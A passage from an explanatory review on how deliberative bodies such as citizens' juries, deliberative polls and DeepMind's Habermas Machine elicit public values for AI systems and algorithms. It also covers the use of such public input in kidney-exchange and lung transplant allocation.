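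The main finding is that deliberation produced a small but consistent increase in opinion mixing, the reshuffling of who is more supportive than whom. On 69 of 71 questions in the first poll and 41 of 44 in the second, Kendall's tau was lower among people who deliberated than among those who only took the surveys. The gap in the first poll was about 0.05, which means that two or three more pairs of people in every 100 changed order after deliberating than after the surveys alone. The gap in the second poll was similar.

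Deliberation also made it harder to predict whether disagreement would rise or fall. Among the controls, disagreement fell on nearly every question. Among people who deliberated, it rose on 28 of the 71 questions in the first poll and on 4 of the 44 in the second.

The controls received no briefing and saw no expert panel, so these differences measure the combined effect of the briefing, the panel and the discussion. People might have changed just as much if they had only read the briefing at home. Goyal and colleagues also ran their statistical tests across questions instead of groups, but the same people answered all 71 questions, so the results are not independent. With more than 6,000 people on each side, chance is still an unlikely explanation for the first poll. However, the very large effect sizes in the paper (1.64 standard deviations for opinion mixing in 2022) describe consistency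 between questions and are not comparable with the 0.31 from the DeepMind experiment.

Goyal and colleagues also studied what people said during a third event, in which 617 people at American colleges and universities discussed political and economic reforms in 116 online rooms. A language model rated 6,232 statements for whether they supported the proposal, gave examples or anecdotes, and added anything new. Support was rated from 0 (opposition) to 2 (support). Rooms whose average statement was one point more supportive moved 1.6 points out of 10 further towards the proposal. This link was stronger where speakers gave more examples, but novelty made no detectable difference.

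These are correlations, since nobody assigned supportive speeches to rooms at random. People may have spoken in favour because the briefing had already convinced them. Goyal and colleagues checked this by looking only at people who had stayed silent on a proposal, and the link remained, at 1.2 points. That makes persuasion more plausible, although silent members had read the same briefing as the speakers. The analysis also treats each room's proposals as separate observations, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are.

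### Who is in the group and how it decides

A common worry is that discussion makes like-minded people more extreme, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called the law of group polarisation. Grönlund, Herne and Setälä tested this in a Finnish experiment published in 2015. They assigned people either to groups that shared a view on immigration or to groups with mixed views, and gave every group a facilitator and rules for respectful discussion. Opponents of immigration became more favourable to it even when they talked only with one another. Because every group had the rules, the experiment doesn't show whether the rules prevented polarisation.

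Caluwaerts and colleagues reviewed 80 papers on deliberation and polarisation in 2023. According to Goyal and colleagues, roughly as many of those papers found that polarisation rose as found that it fell. Some of the disagreement may arise because researchers define polarisation in at least nine ways. Counting papers also gives a study of five groups the same weight as a study of 2,000. The review is good evidence against any simple rule that deliberation raises or lowers polarisation, but an organiser can't use it to predict which will happen in a particular jury.

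The decision rule can affect who speaks. Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012) asked five-person groups to agree on a principle for distributing income, and randomly varied the number of women in each group and whether it decided by majority or unanimously. When there were few women, they spoke much less than men under majority rule, but the gap disappeared when the group had to be unanimous. It also disappeared under majority rule when there were many women. So neither rule is fairer in every group. If a clinic jury includes only one or two people from the valley, the result suggests that requiring unanimity might help them get heard, but the experiment was about gender, not where people live.

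### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind has also tested a system in which participants don't talk to each other. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) built the "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. It collects people's opinions separately and drafts a statement that all of them might endorse.

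The groups usually had five members. Each person spent five minutes writing a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model then drafted 16 possible group statements. A second model, the "personalised reward model", used a person's paragraph to predict how strongly that person would agree with a given draft.

Tessler and colleagues trained the second model on rankings that earlier participants had made. They used a standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the gap between two scores into the probability that someone prefers draft A to draft B:

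probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%, and if A scores one point higher, it is 73%. The model's only information about a person is what they have written, so its prediction will be vague if their paragraph is vague.

The system then turns each person's predicted scores into a ranking of the drafts and holds a simulated election. Suppose it has drafted three statements about the clinic, one favouring the town, one favouring the valley and one proposing an even split.

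| Participant | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Town | Split | Valley |
| Ben | Town | Split | Valley |
| Carl | Valley | Split | Town |
| Dina | Valley | Split | Town |
| Ed | Split | Town | Valley |

Only one person ranks the split first, but it wins because it beats both the town statement and the valley statement by three votes to two. Sometimes no draft beats all the others, because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The system's voting rule, the Schulze method, then compares chains of victories by the narrowest win in each. This rule prevents two nearly identical drafts from splitting the vote and letting a third win.

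The simulated election only selects a shortlist of statements, which participants rank before writing critiques of the winner. The system uses the critiques to draft new versions, and participants rank those too. In a later review, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) say that the simulated election contributed more than any other part of the system to how strongly people endorsed the statements. They add that the system uses rankings because adding up scores assumes that one person's strength of feeling is comparable with another's, and could reward people who exaggerate.

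To compare the system with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each a mediator. The mediators had some training and were promised a bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority's view. The result is limited because the human mediators were amateurs and the test left out the critiques.

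The critiques seem to have improved the statements. In a separate test with 50 groups, people ranked revised statements from a system given their critiques above statements from a system that wasn't. Everyone had written critiques, so the preference wasn't just people liking what they had worked on.

The system also brought opinions closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the percentage of a group on one side of a question minus the percentage on the other. Across 349 groups, agreement rose by an average of about 8 points. In a group of five, one person changing sides usually moves agreement by 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one person joining the majority in one of every five groups. In another 75 groups, people only read and rated one another's opinions, and agreement did not change.

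People in this comparison group never discussed anything. DeepMind's summary calls the group "unmediated", which could wrongly suggest that ordinary discussion failed where the machine succeeded. The result shows that reading a shared statement brings people together more than reading four separate paragraphs does. AI may have little to do with this effect, because opinions also converged in the rounds that a human mediator won.

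Tessler and colleagues tested whether a mediator that seeks agreement sides with the majority by converting the texts into numbers that represent their position on the question. Minorities made up 29% of the groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 after the critiques, slightly more than their share. Even so, participants moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. The majority grew in about 30% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%.

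The closest the system has come to a citizens' jury is a "virtual citizens' assembly" of 200 people, whom the Sortition Foundation selected to match the British population. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks and considered nine questions. On five of them, opinions moved in a consistent direction across groups. Support for reducing the prison population, for example, rose from 60% to 75%. Tessler and colleagues found no significant evidence that slanted statements had caused the shifts, but the assembly had no control group, so some of the movement could have come from people answering the same questions twice. The participants also heard no witnesses. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the system can't check facts and that ill-informed opinions may produce an ill-informed statement.

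Palomo Hernández objects to the whole approach in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, arguing that the system gives too much weight to agreement, confines participation to a private exchange with a machine and reduces people to supplying opinions and rating the results. In the 2026 review, Tessler and colleagues respond to the point about agreement by noting that a group statement can record a disagreement, so people know what to discuss next. They largely concede the point about privacy. People who never meet may speak more freely, but they have little chance to build trust, and it is unknown whether they will stand by the result as firmly as people who do meet.

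The review also warns that the reward model may predict some people's preferences less accurately than others', for instance if they write in non-standard English. The simulated election would then count every vote equally but get more of these people's votes wrong. Tessler and colleagues suggest letting participants see and correct the predictions. Someone could also try to steer the outcome by misstating their opinion, and nobody yet knows how well that would work when real policy is at stake.

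### How far these groups are from a jury

Randomised experiments now provide evidence on several design features. Talking to a chatbot beforehand can improve how people argue, critiques can improve a group statement, and the decision rule can change who speaks. Each result concerns one outcome, and none of the experiments shows that people reached better judgements. There is no such evidence on the choice between information and discussion, though organisers spend most of their time and money on those two things. None of these experiments varies how long a jury lasts, how large it is or who chooses the witnesses.

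The groups were also very different from a jury:

| Study | People talking or writing together | Time | Evidence provided |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* | 3 | About 30 minutes in all | A short summary |
| Tessler and colleagues, main experiments | Usually 5 | About an hour for three questions | None |
| Goyal and colleagues, Meta polls | Typically 5 to 12 | Up to four sessions | Briefing and expert panels |
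| Bloomfield Track jury | 12 | Four days | Site visit and eight witness sessions |

If a jury sits for six hours a day, the average of 4.1 days is about 25 hours, or 100 times as long as a group spent on one question with the Habermas Machine. Short experiments can't show whether the effects they find would weaken or strengthen over that time. They could weaken, because a seven-minute warm-up may affect a short chat a great deal but have almost no effect by a jury's third day. Most of the chatbot's effects on people's attitudes had faded by the end of a single discussion. But effects could also strengthen if a confident speaker gains influence each day or if jurors come to trust one another enough to change their minds.

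Running the same experiments on real juries would be expensive. A researcher would need about 330 juries, split between two designs, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.31 standard deviations on a group measure such as the DQI. The OECD counted only 716 deliberative processes of all kinds in more than four decades. For an outcome measured on each juror, such as the weight they would give a valley patient, 58 juries of 12 would be enough if the within-jury correlation were 0.1. A cheaper option is to vary one feature between the small tables of a large citizens' assembly, where everyone hears the same witnesses. The researcher would have to collect the answers before the tables report back to the full assembly, because they are no longer separate groups after that.

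## What citizens' juries on AI were asked and what they returned

Organisers have put questions about AI to several citizens' juries and large deliberative polls. Most of these lasted days and let participants hear witnesses or gave them a briefing, so their answers are closer than those from the short experiments to the considered judgements a developer might want to use. The form of an answer determines what a developer can compute from it. A vote between systems of known accuracy limits the values a weight in the objective function can take, but a principle such as "be fair" allows almost any value.

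### Accuracy or an explanation

In February 2019 two British juries spent five days considering whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if that makes the decisions less accurate. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes the juries, which had 18 people each and met in Manchester and Coventry. Both had the same facilitators, materials and witnesses. One witness argued for accuracy and another for explanations, while two others covered the trade-off and the law.

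The jurors then considered four decisions an AI might make, and for each they chose one of three imaginary systems. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, co-commissioned the juries, and the ICO's *Project explAIn* (2019) gives the accuracy of each system. System B's partial explanation would reveal which factors mattered but not how they mattered. The 36 jurors voted as follows:

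| Decision | A: 75% accurate, full explanation | B: 85% accurate, partial explanation | C: 95% accurate, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching a donor kidney to a patient | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Choosing offenders for rehabilitation instead of prosecution | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the medical cases, most jurors wanted the right answer quickly and thought an explanation could wait. As jurors in Coventry put it, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won." Job applicants and offenders could use an explanation to do better next time or to challenge a biased decision. Jurors also doubted that there is always one best person for a job, so accuracy mattered less to them in hiring. In the offender case, System A got the most votes, but 21 of the 36 jurors gave up a full explanation for more accuracy.

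Each vote limits how much that juror could value an explanation. Suppose a juror scores a system by adding its accuracy to the value of its explanation, measured in percentage points of accuracy. A juror who chose C must value a partial explanation at less than 10 points and a full one at less than 20. A juror who chose B must value a partial explanation at more than 10 points, and the step from partial to full at less than 10.

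This rules out a formula that a programmer might easily have picked, in which a partial explanation is worth half a full one. Under that formula B could never win, because C would win whenever a full explanation was worth less than 20 points and A would win whenever it was worth more. Yet B was the clear favourite for job applications. But the votes don't determine exactly how much an explanation is worth. The 31 votes for C in the stroke case are as consistent with an explanation worth 19 points as with one worth nothing.

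Jurors also rated how important it was for people to receive an explanation. In the kidney case, 13 of the 36 said it was very or fairly important, but only three gave up any accuracy to get one. Van der Veer and colleagues suspect that a similar gap helps explain why 88% of 170 doctors preferred explainable AI in an earlier survey, which didn't ask them to accept more errors in return.

The two juries voted similarly on three of the four decisions. The exception was job applications, where the Manchester jury gave each system six votes and the Coventry jury gave B 14 of its 18. If jurors voted independently and the cities did not differ, a gap at least this large would occur about 2% of the time on any one decision, and about 8% of the time on at least one of four. The gap could be due to chance, but jurors in each room may also have influenced one another.

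The contrast between medicine and the other settings is less certain than it looks from the vote counts, because the witnesses also differed. For the medical cases, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and from someone who supports people after a stroke. For the others, they heard from recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, but not from a rejected applicant or an offender. McGrath (2021) argues in *Accuracy and Explainability in Artificial Intelligence* that additional measures and other forms of explanation could have produced different findings.

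The verdict informed guidance from the ICO and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. The guidance tells organisations to consider the context when they explain AI decisions. No juror had wanted explanations in every context. But the guidance is for people who run AI systems, and nobody turned the votes into an objective function.

### Rationing electricity in Brussels

A jury in Brussels had to draft rules for a system that did not exist, whereas the British jurors chose among finished options. Pop Stefanija and Heyman (2026), in *Deliberating the algorithmic future*, asked residents how an AI should share out electricity during a brownout, when there isn't enough for every household. An outside organisation selected 20 people by lottery from about 100 volunteers. Only 14 came to the first session, 12 to the second and nine to the last, even though the organisers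 paid them and held the sessions at weekends.

The three sessions lasted eight hours each. Jurors heard from a computer scientist and a legal scholar, wrote stories about life under such a system, and tried to decide which of two fictional households should get power first. According to Rogliano and Pop Stefanija in the interview *Ana Pop Stefanija*, the jurors identified 29 types of household and prioritised five, and listed 30 values and called five crucial. They also agreed on seven principles, each attaching an instruction to a value. To respect solidarity, for example, the system must redistribute in favour of the disadvantaged.

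Pop Stefanija and Heyman admit that the list looks much like the abstract principles that experts produce, which the jury was supposed to improve on. They blame this partly on how early the project was. Jurors kept asking what data the system would use and how it would decide, but nobody could answer because there was no data or model yet. The principles have had no known effect on a working system.

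### What the programmer would still have to decide

The first of the seven principles requires the system to "guarantee the primary needs of everyone". Suppose 100 homes share 60 kilowatts. If primary needs mean a fridge, some lights and a phone charger, at 0.3 kilowatts per home, the system can meet them all and has 30 kilowatts left. If they also include a little electric heating, bringing the total to 0.8 kilowatts per home, the homes need 80 kilowatts and the system cannot meet the guarantee.

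The programmer must then choose what happens instead. The system could supply 75 homes in full and cut off the other 25, or give all 100 homes three quarters of what they need. The second option seems to fit the word "everyone" better, but a heater that needs full power may not run at all on three quarters of it.

The programmer also has to decide whether a family of five needs more than someone living alone, and how long each need can wait, since a fridge stays cold for an hour without power but a ventilator stops. The system also has to find out which homes have a ventilator. This brings the first principle into conflict with two others, that the system should collect as little data as possible and that it should exclude "certain discriminatory data". A person's age or disability could be discriminatory data, or it could be what the system needs to protect them.

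The jury's choice of five priority households would answer some of this by showing who comes first, but not how much power a lower-priority home should lose so that a higher-priority one can have more. Pop Stefanija expected coding the results into an algorithm to be "a real challenge" and wondered whether technology should decide such things at all.

### Advice to institutions

Many juries on AI return nothing that an algorithm could optimise, because they were asked about institutions. The jury "AI and Freedom" in the German state of Baden-Württemberg, for example, considered what publicly funded AI research should aim for and how citizens could take part in it. *Citizens' jury wants more participation in AI research* (2025) reports that the organisers invited 3,239 randomly chosen people and selected 40 of the 156 who were interested. Fewer than one in 20 were willing to take part, so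 the jurors may have been unusually keen on the subject.

The members met in four places between September and November 2024 and made nine recommendations, including secure infrastructure for donating data, a collection point for research proposals, and a permanent citizens' jury on AI in transport. The state's science minister received the recommendations in March 2025. A group of machine-learning researchers at the University of Tübingen then discussed how it might implement them, and the organisers presented their experience of the jury to a cabinet committee. These meetings are evidence that the recommendations received attention, but not yet that they changed the research programme.

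Canada's assemblies on democratic expression gave similar advice. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* lists a digital regulator, an ombudsperson and transparency in algorithmic decisions among the assemblies' recommendations. A government can act on these recommendations without assigning any weights.

### Conditions and survey answers

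Organisers who want rules for a system can ask for them in the question. In 2018 the RSA, a British charity, and DeepMind asked 29 jurors: "Under what conditions, if any, is it appropriate to use an automated decision system?" The natural answer is a list of conditions, which is closer to a constraint than a general recommendation is. The organisers also planned to test the jury's conclusions in two workshops with people whom such systems might affect more than other people.

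Polls can also produce conditions. In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India took part in an online deliberative poll on AI agents, systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. The poll involved Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial ones. They were more open to the riskier tasks if the agent had safeguards, such as needing the user's approval before completing an action. They also preferred agents to ask users about cultural norms instead of assuming them.

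The approval condition is one of the most usable results from any of these deliberations, because a developer could program an agent to stop and ask for approval. The developer would still have to decide what counts as a final action. For example, an agent that moves money between a user's own accounts to pay a bill could ask only before the payment, or before both the transfer and the payment. The companies welcomed the findings, but the announcement doesn't mention any product they changed as a result. The lab planned a second forum for 2026, with more companies and a wider scope.

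A month before the forum, the same lab ran a national poll on AI policy in the United States. According to the lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado discussed proposals from Colorado's AI law, which regulates algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people. The topics included work, healthcare, housing, consumer rights and the legal duties of companies that develop or use such systems. The lab compared the participants with control groups of 273 people nationally and 67 in Colorado.

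Unlike the juries, this poll had control groups, but its groups were small. If half of each group supported a proposal, chance could easily produce a gap of 9 percentage points between the national groups and 18 points between the Colorado ones. These figures compare only the final answers, and taking into account the answers from before the deliberation would shrink them. So a large shift in opinion could show up in the Colorado sample, but a modest one probably would not. Meta's earlier polls, the source of the findings on opinion mixing, were much larger.

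### Five forms of answer

These bodies returned answers in five forms, and most returned more than one.

| Form | Example | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Create a permanent jury on AI in transport | What an institution should do | What any algorithm should maximise |
| Condition | Get the user's approval before completing a risky action | When an action is allowed | What counts as risky or complete |
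| Ranking | Five household types get priority in a brownout | Who comes first | How much others should lose for their sake |
| Rating | Explaining a kidney match is "fairly important" | How strongly a person feels | What they would give up for it |
| Reason | A rejected applicant can use feedback to improve | Why the answer might differ elsewhere | How much the reason should count |

The British votes belong with the rankings, although each records only a juror's first choice. They are more informative than the Brussels priorities because each option came with an accuracy figure. Without those figures, the 36 votes would have shown that most jurors preferred C in the medical cases, but not how much accuracy it took to persuade them.

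A jury's reasons can help predict its verdict on cases it never considered. The British jurors did not vote on loans. If they wanted explanations for job applicants because feedback helps people improve, they would probably want them for borrowers too, since someone who learns why a bank refused them can pay off a debt and apply again. This is still a guess, but a better one than a programmer could make from the vote counts alone, which don't show whether a loan is more like a job application or a kidney transplant.

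### How experts and framing shape the verdict

The Brussels organisers told facilitators to discourage jurors from asking whether AI should ration electricity at all, since the research project was about how it might do so. One juror objected in a questionnaire that there had been "no debate about if AI is necessary". The seven principles therefore describe how the system should behave if somebody builds it, and are not evidence that the jurors accepted it. The RSA's question was less restrictive, because the words "if any" allowed jurors to answer that no conditions would be enough.

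The British question also narrowed the answers because jurors could not choose a system that was both highly accurate and fully explained. Some experts consider this a false choice. The ICO knew of this objection but kept the trade-off so that jurors would have to show how much explanations mattered to them. It also accepts that the juries may have overemphasised the accuracy of some systems and heard too little about how they can break down. Van der Veer and colleagues add that a simple model is sometimes about as accurate as a complex one. A hospital with such a model could not cite the 31 votes for C as a reason to buy an unexplainable one.

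Witnesses influence what jurors think about as well as what they know. In a one-day British jury in 2019, 12 people listed criteria for trusting systems that make decisions from data. They then heard a researcher describe five benefits and five risks, the last of which was that people defer too readily to such systems. Most of the questions afterwards were about that risk. The jurors added six criteria, four of which related directly to that risk, including a demand for constant human oversight. None of the six made the top five when jurors ranked the criteria straight afterwards, but a human fail-safe was in the final five at the end of the day.

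This doesn't prove that the researcher distorted the verdict, since the jurors may have heard about a real problem and responded sensibly. But another speaker might have ended on a different risk, and the jurors might then have chosen different criteria. In Brussels, members of local energy-sharing groups could have testified about living with limited power, but Pop Stefanija and Heyman did not include them, partly for practical reasons and partly because of their own assumptions about who counts as an expert.

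An organiser could measure this influence by giving two juries the same question but different, competent witnesses. No organiser of these juries did this. The Manchester and Coventry juries came closest, but they heard the same witnesses, so their agreement on three of the four decisions shows only that the result held with different jurors.

### Which questions suit an assembly

Some questions may be wrong for a jury however well the organisers choose the witnesses. *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) separates four tasks. Assemblies are well suited to stating what a society values and how much risk it will accept, and to judging afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. They are badly suited to working out why an AI system failed, because that needs specialists and a quick answer and can involve information that is dangerous to share. In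 an emergency, officials have to act fast, but an assembly could set limits on their powers in advance.

On this view, a jury could help write an objective function and later review what the system did, but it should not debug the system. The boundary isn't always clear. An engineer who counts a ventilator as a primary need but not a heater is making a value judgement, even if the choice looks like a technical detail.

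The global assembly that Landemore and Tang propose would face a much bigger question, how fast to develop the most advanced AI. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both said progress should slow down. Landemore and Tang argue that this isn't enough, because each company fears its rivals will carry on, and the American and Chinese governments fear the same of each other. They compare the situation to the stag hunt in game theory, where hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone.

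Suppose a company values a shared slowdown at 5, racing ahead at 2 and slowing down alone at 0. It should slow down if it thinks its rival is more than 40% likely to do the same, since 5 × 0.4 equals 2. Landemore and Tang want to raise companies' confidence that their rivals will slow down, through inspections and a witness whom all sides trust. They argue that inspectors hired by the companies can't fully serve as that witness, because the companies also set the risk thresholds. An assembly that represented humanity and was independent of companies and governments might be able to.

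The argument depends on the payoffs. If a company assigned a value of 6 to racing ahead while its rival slowed down, it would do better to race even if it were sure the rival would keep its word. If it also preferred racing to slowing down while the rival raced, more trust would not persuade it to slow down. Landemore and Tang reply that a temporary lead could ruin everyone, including the leader, so a company that understood the danger would prefer the shared slowdown. Whether companies and governments see it that way is a factual question that an assembly can't settle.

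Their proposal can fit Xiyue's division. An assembly could answer questions of values, such as how much risk of catastrophe is acceptable in return for faster medical progress, and inspectors could judge whether a particular model exceeds that risk. Speed is a harder problem, because the Brussels jury took about nine months from preparation to report and a global assembly would presumably take longer, while the companies release new models every few months.

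Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (2026), suggests starting with a faster process, in which AI models would consult hundreds of millions of people online about what they want from AI and what it should never be allowed to do, and produce an interim draft within months. People would then correct the draft through online deliberation, and national assemblies, followed by a global one, could replace it. Landemore cites Anthropic's use of public input to train a model as evidence that the first stage can work, but accepts that the people consulted may not be representative and that models tend to compress the world's moral diversity when they summarise it.

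Others doubt that assemblies deserve so much attention. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticises research on AI and democracy for concentrating on lotteries and deliberation, and notes that these ideas have inspired AI companies to fund such work. A company that pays for an assembly can also influence what the assembly is asked. Participants might be asked how an AI agent should request approval, but never whether the company should release the agent.

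## Asking about outcomes, rules or single decisions

Organisers also decide how general a question should be. A jury on lung transplants could say which of two patients should get a pair of lungs, which rule should rank everyone on the waiting list, or which overall results the system should aim for. A programmer can use each kind of answer differently.

### One pair of lungs, three questions

Suppose Ruth will probably die within weeks without new lungs and would live about three years with them. Sam can wait most of a year and would live about ten years with them. Doctors rate each patient from 0 to 100 for urgency and for expected survival after a transplant. Ruth gets 80 and 40, and Sam gets 30 and 70. The system combines the two ratings:

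score = *u* × urgency + (1 − *u*) × survival

Asking the jurors about this single decision narrows the range of *u*. Ruth scores higher than Sam only when *u* is above 0.375, so a juror who accepts this kind of formula and chooses Ruth must want a value above that. Comparisons between other patients would narrow the range further.

A juror asked about the rule might answer that urgency should count twice as much as survival. That sets *u* at two thirds, and the programmer can rank the whole waiting list at once (Ruth gets 67 and Sam 43). But the juror has not learned how many people would die under this rule.

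A question about outcomes supplies that information. *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Miller and Alcorn, 2021), a briefing for the board that sets American transplant policy, gives simulated results for several rules. The three below all give urgency about twice as much weight as survival, but they differ in the weight they give to placement efficiency, which favours patients near the donor.

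| Weight on efficiency | Deaths on the waiting list | Median distance from donor to patient |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 231 | 345 nautical miles |
| 15% | 236 | 288 nautical miles |
| 20% | 247 | 245 nautical miles |

Shorter journeys make transplants cheaper and easier to organise. Suppose a juror would accept one more death only if the median distance fell by at least 5 miles. Moving from 10% to 15% cuts the distance by 57 miles and adds 5 deaths, or about 11 miles per extra death, which the juror would accept. The next step cuts only about 4 miles per extra death, so 15% is the best of the three rules. The programmer could also use the juror's answer to search thousands of other rules, including ones nobody on the jury had thought of.

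### Values mixed with predictions

When people choose between rules, their choice reflects both what they want and what they think each rule will do. *Chain of Alignment* calls this mixture normative-empirical conflation. Its example is Alice, who rates a chatbot's replies to someone in a health crisis. She wants the person to survive, but she has no medical training, so she may favour a reply that makes survival less likely.

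The paper models a person's support for an action by taking each outcome, multiplying how much the person values it by how much they expect the action to change its likelihood, and adding up the results. Two people with the same values can therefore disagree if they expect the action to have different effects. Suppose Ana and Ben are voting on whether urgency should count for more, and both think every death matters equally.

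| | Ana expects | Ben expects |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths on the waiting list | 30 fewer | 30 fewer |
| Deaths soon after a transplant | 10 more | 45 more |
| All deaths | 20 fewer | 15 more |
| Vote | For | Against |

Anyone who saw only the votes would conclude that Ana cares more about the sickest patients. A programmer might even choose a compromise between the two jurors' votes, although they have no moral disagreement. If a good forecast showed 12 more deaths after transplants, both would vote for the change. Conflation can also hide real disagreement, because jurors with different values may happen to pick the same rule.

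*Chain of Alignment* proposes asking the public only which outcomes they want, and using the best available predictions in place of each person's own. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) argue similarly about heart transplants in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*. They say that asking people to compare patients confuses means with ends, and that people should instead say what the system ought to achieve and let an optimiser work out how.

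Totals for the whole system also include everyone else on the list and what happens to Sam if he keeps waiting, both of which a choice between Ruth and Sam leaves out. Answers about outcomes last longer too. If a new drug lets patients like Ruth wait safely for months, the best rule will change, but the jury's view of how to trade deaths against distance may stay the same.

People may also find outcomes easier to agree on. In the experiment in *Chain of Alignment*, at least 96% of participants supported the stated objectives, while 76% had supported a mental health policy produced by an earlier process. *Chain of Alignment* suggests that the gap arises because people no longer have to predict what a policy will do. But objectives such as helping users understand a diagnosis are also vaguer than a policy, and people agree more readily on vague statements.

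### Choosing between kidney patients

Earlier researchers mostly asked about single decisions. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) is a well-known example. A kidney exchange helps patients who have a willing donor of the wrong blood type by letting two or more of them swap donors. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that produces the most transplants. Several sets often tie, and Freedman and colleagues used the public's judgements to choose between them.

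The researchers first asked 100 people online which features of a patient should and should not count. The most popular features to count were age, behaviour that affects health, and general health, although the instructions had used age as an example. Another 289 people then chose between imaginary patients, who were 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major illness. Each person judged all 28 possible pairs of the eight patients.

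The researchers turned these choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which the Habermas Machine also uses. In their version, the probability that someone picks patient A over patient B is A's score divided by the sum of the two scores. The young, healthy patient who rarely drank scored 1, and the same patient with cancer in remission scored 0.236, so the model predicts that about 81% of people would choose the first patient. The scores depend on how often people choose each patient, not on how strongly they prefer one, so a score four times as high doesn't mean that people think the first patient's life is worth four times as much. If everyone slightly preferred the first patient, the ratio between the scores would be enormous.

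Nobody had been asked whether to save one favoured patient or two others, so Freedman and colleagues used the scores only to break ties and never let them reduce the number of transplants. In simulations of five years of matching, about 62% of pairs found a match with or without the scores. But with the scores, the most favoured patients found a match nearly twice as often as the least favoured. Almost all of this difference was among pairs whose blood types made them hard to match.

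When the researchers replaced the scores with nearly equal numbers in the same order, the matches hardly changed. A ranking of patients was therefore enough to break ties, but a system that had to weigh one patient against two would need more than a ranking.

The survey also mixed values with predictions. Someone who ranked heavy drinkers lower might have thought they deserved a kidney less, or might have expected the kidney to fail sooner. Only the second view should change if a doctor says that past drinking makes no difference to how long the kidney lasts. Freedman and colleagues recognised part of this problem, noting that people making such judgements should be able to ask experts about, for instance, the prognosis for skin cancer in remission. They presented the work as a proof of concept and advised against using its weights in a real exchange.

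### Weighing priorities for lungs

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the American transplant system, put public judgements into a real policy. It wanted to give each lung patient a single score instead of ranking patients by category. UNOS, the non-profit that managed the work, wanted a model that separated clinical decisions from ethical ones.

The ethical part used the analytic hierarchy process, in which people compare priorities two at a time and a calculation turns their answers into weights. Participants said which of two attributes, such as blood type and distance, should matter more if everything else were equal, and by how much, on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely important). *Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Alcorn, 2020) reports that 196 people took part and spent about eight minutes each on average. Transplant hospital staff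 made up 44% of them and patients 31%.

The table compares their weights with those the network used before and after. Researchers estimated the old weights from how the previous rules ranked patients.

| Priority | Old rules | Public exercise | Score from 2023 | Score from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 7% | 18% | 25% | 23.6% |
| Survival after transplant | 3% | 19% | 25% | 23.6% |
| Patients under 18 | 4% | 22% | 20% | 18.9% |
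| Hard-to-match biology | 5% | 18% | 15% | 14.2% |
| Past living donors | – | 11% | 5% | 4.7% |
| Distance and travel | 81% | 10% | 10% | 15% |

The 81% for location comes from comparing a patient at the donor's hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away. Over more realistic distances, location still counted for more than any other factor, but for far less than 81%. The public exercise had a similar problem, because nobody can sensibly say whether distance matters more than urgency without knowing how many miles and how many days are involved.

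The participants' comments contain many predictions. One participant opposed always treating the sickest first because people would have to become very ill before they could get lungs, which would lead to worse results. Another favoured the sickest because doctors can't foresee infections and other things that affect survival. The two may have wanted the same results.

The committee in charge looked at outcomes before it settled on a score. It had researchers simulate weights close to those from the exercise, studied the predicted deaths and distances, and revised the weights. Under the final version, the simulation predicted that deaths on the waiting list would fall from 435 to 260, but that the median distance would rise from 195 to 353 nautical miles. The 196 participants had put efficiency last without seeing these figures. Nobody had asked them whether they would accept longer journeys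 in return for 175 fewer deaths, though they might well have agreed.

The score took effect in March 2023. Medical Xpress (2024) reports that lung transplants rose by 11.2% overall but fell from 646 to 601 for patients with blood type O. These patients can only receive lungs from type O donors, and more of those lungs were going to patients with other blood types. *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type*, by Lyden, Valapour and colleagues, explains that the simulation behind the policy contained an error. The network changed the points for blood type that September. Three months later, transplants for type O patients had risen by 11.6%, according to *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase*, a notice from HRSA, the government agency that oversees the network. The median distance had also grown, from 379 to 417 nautical miles.

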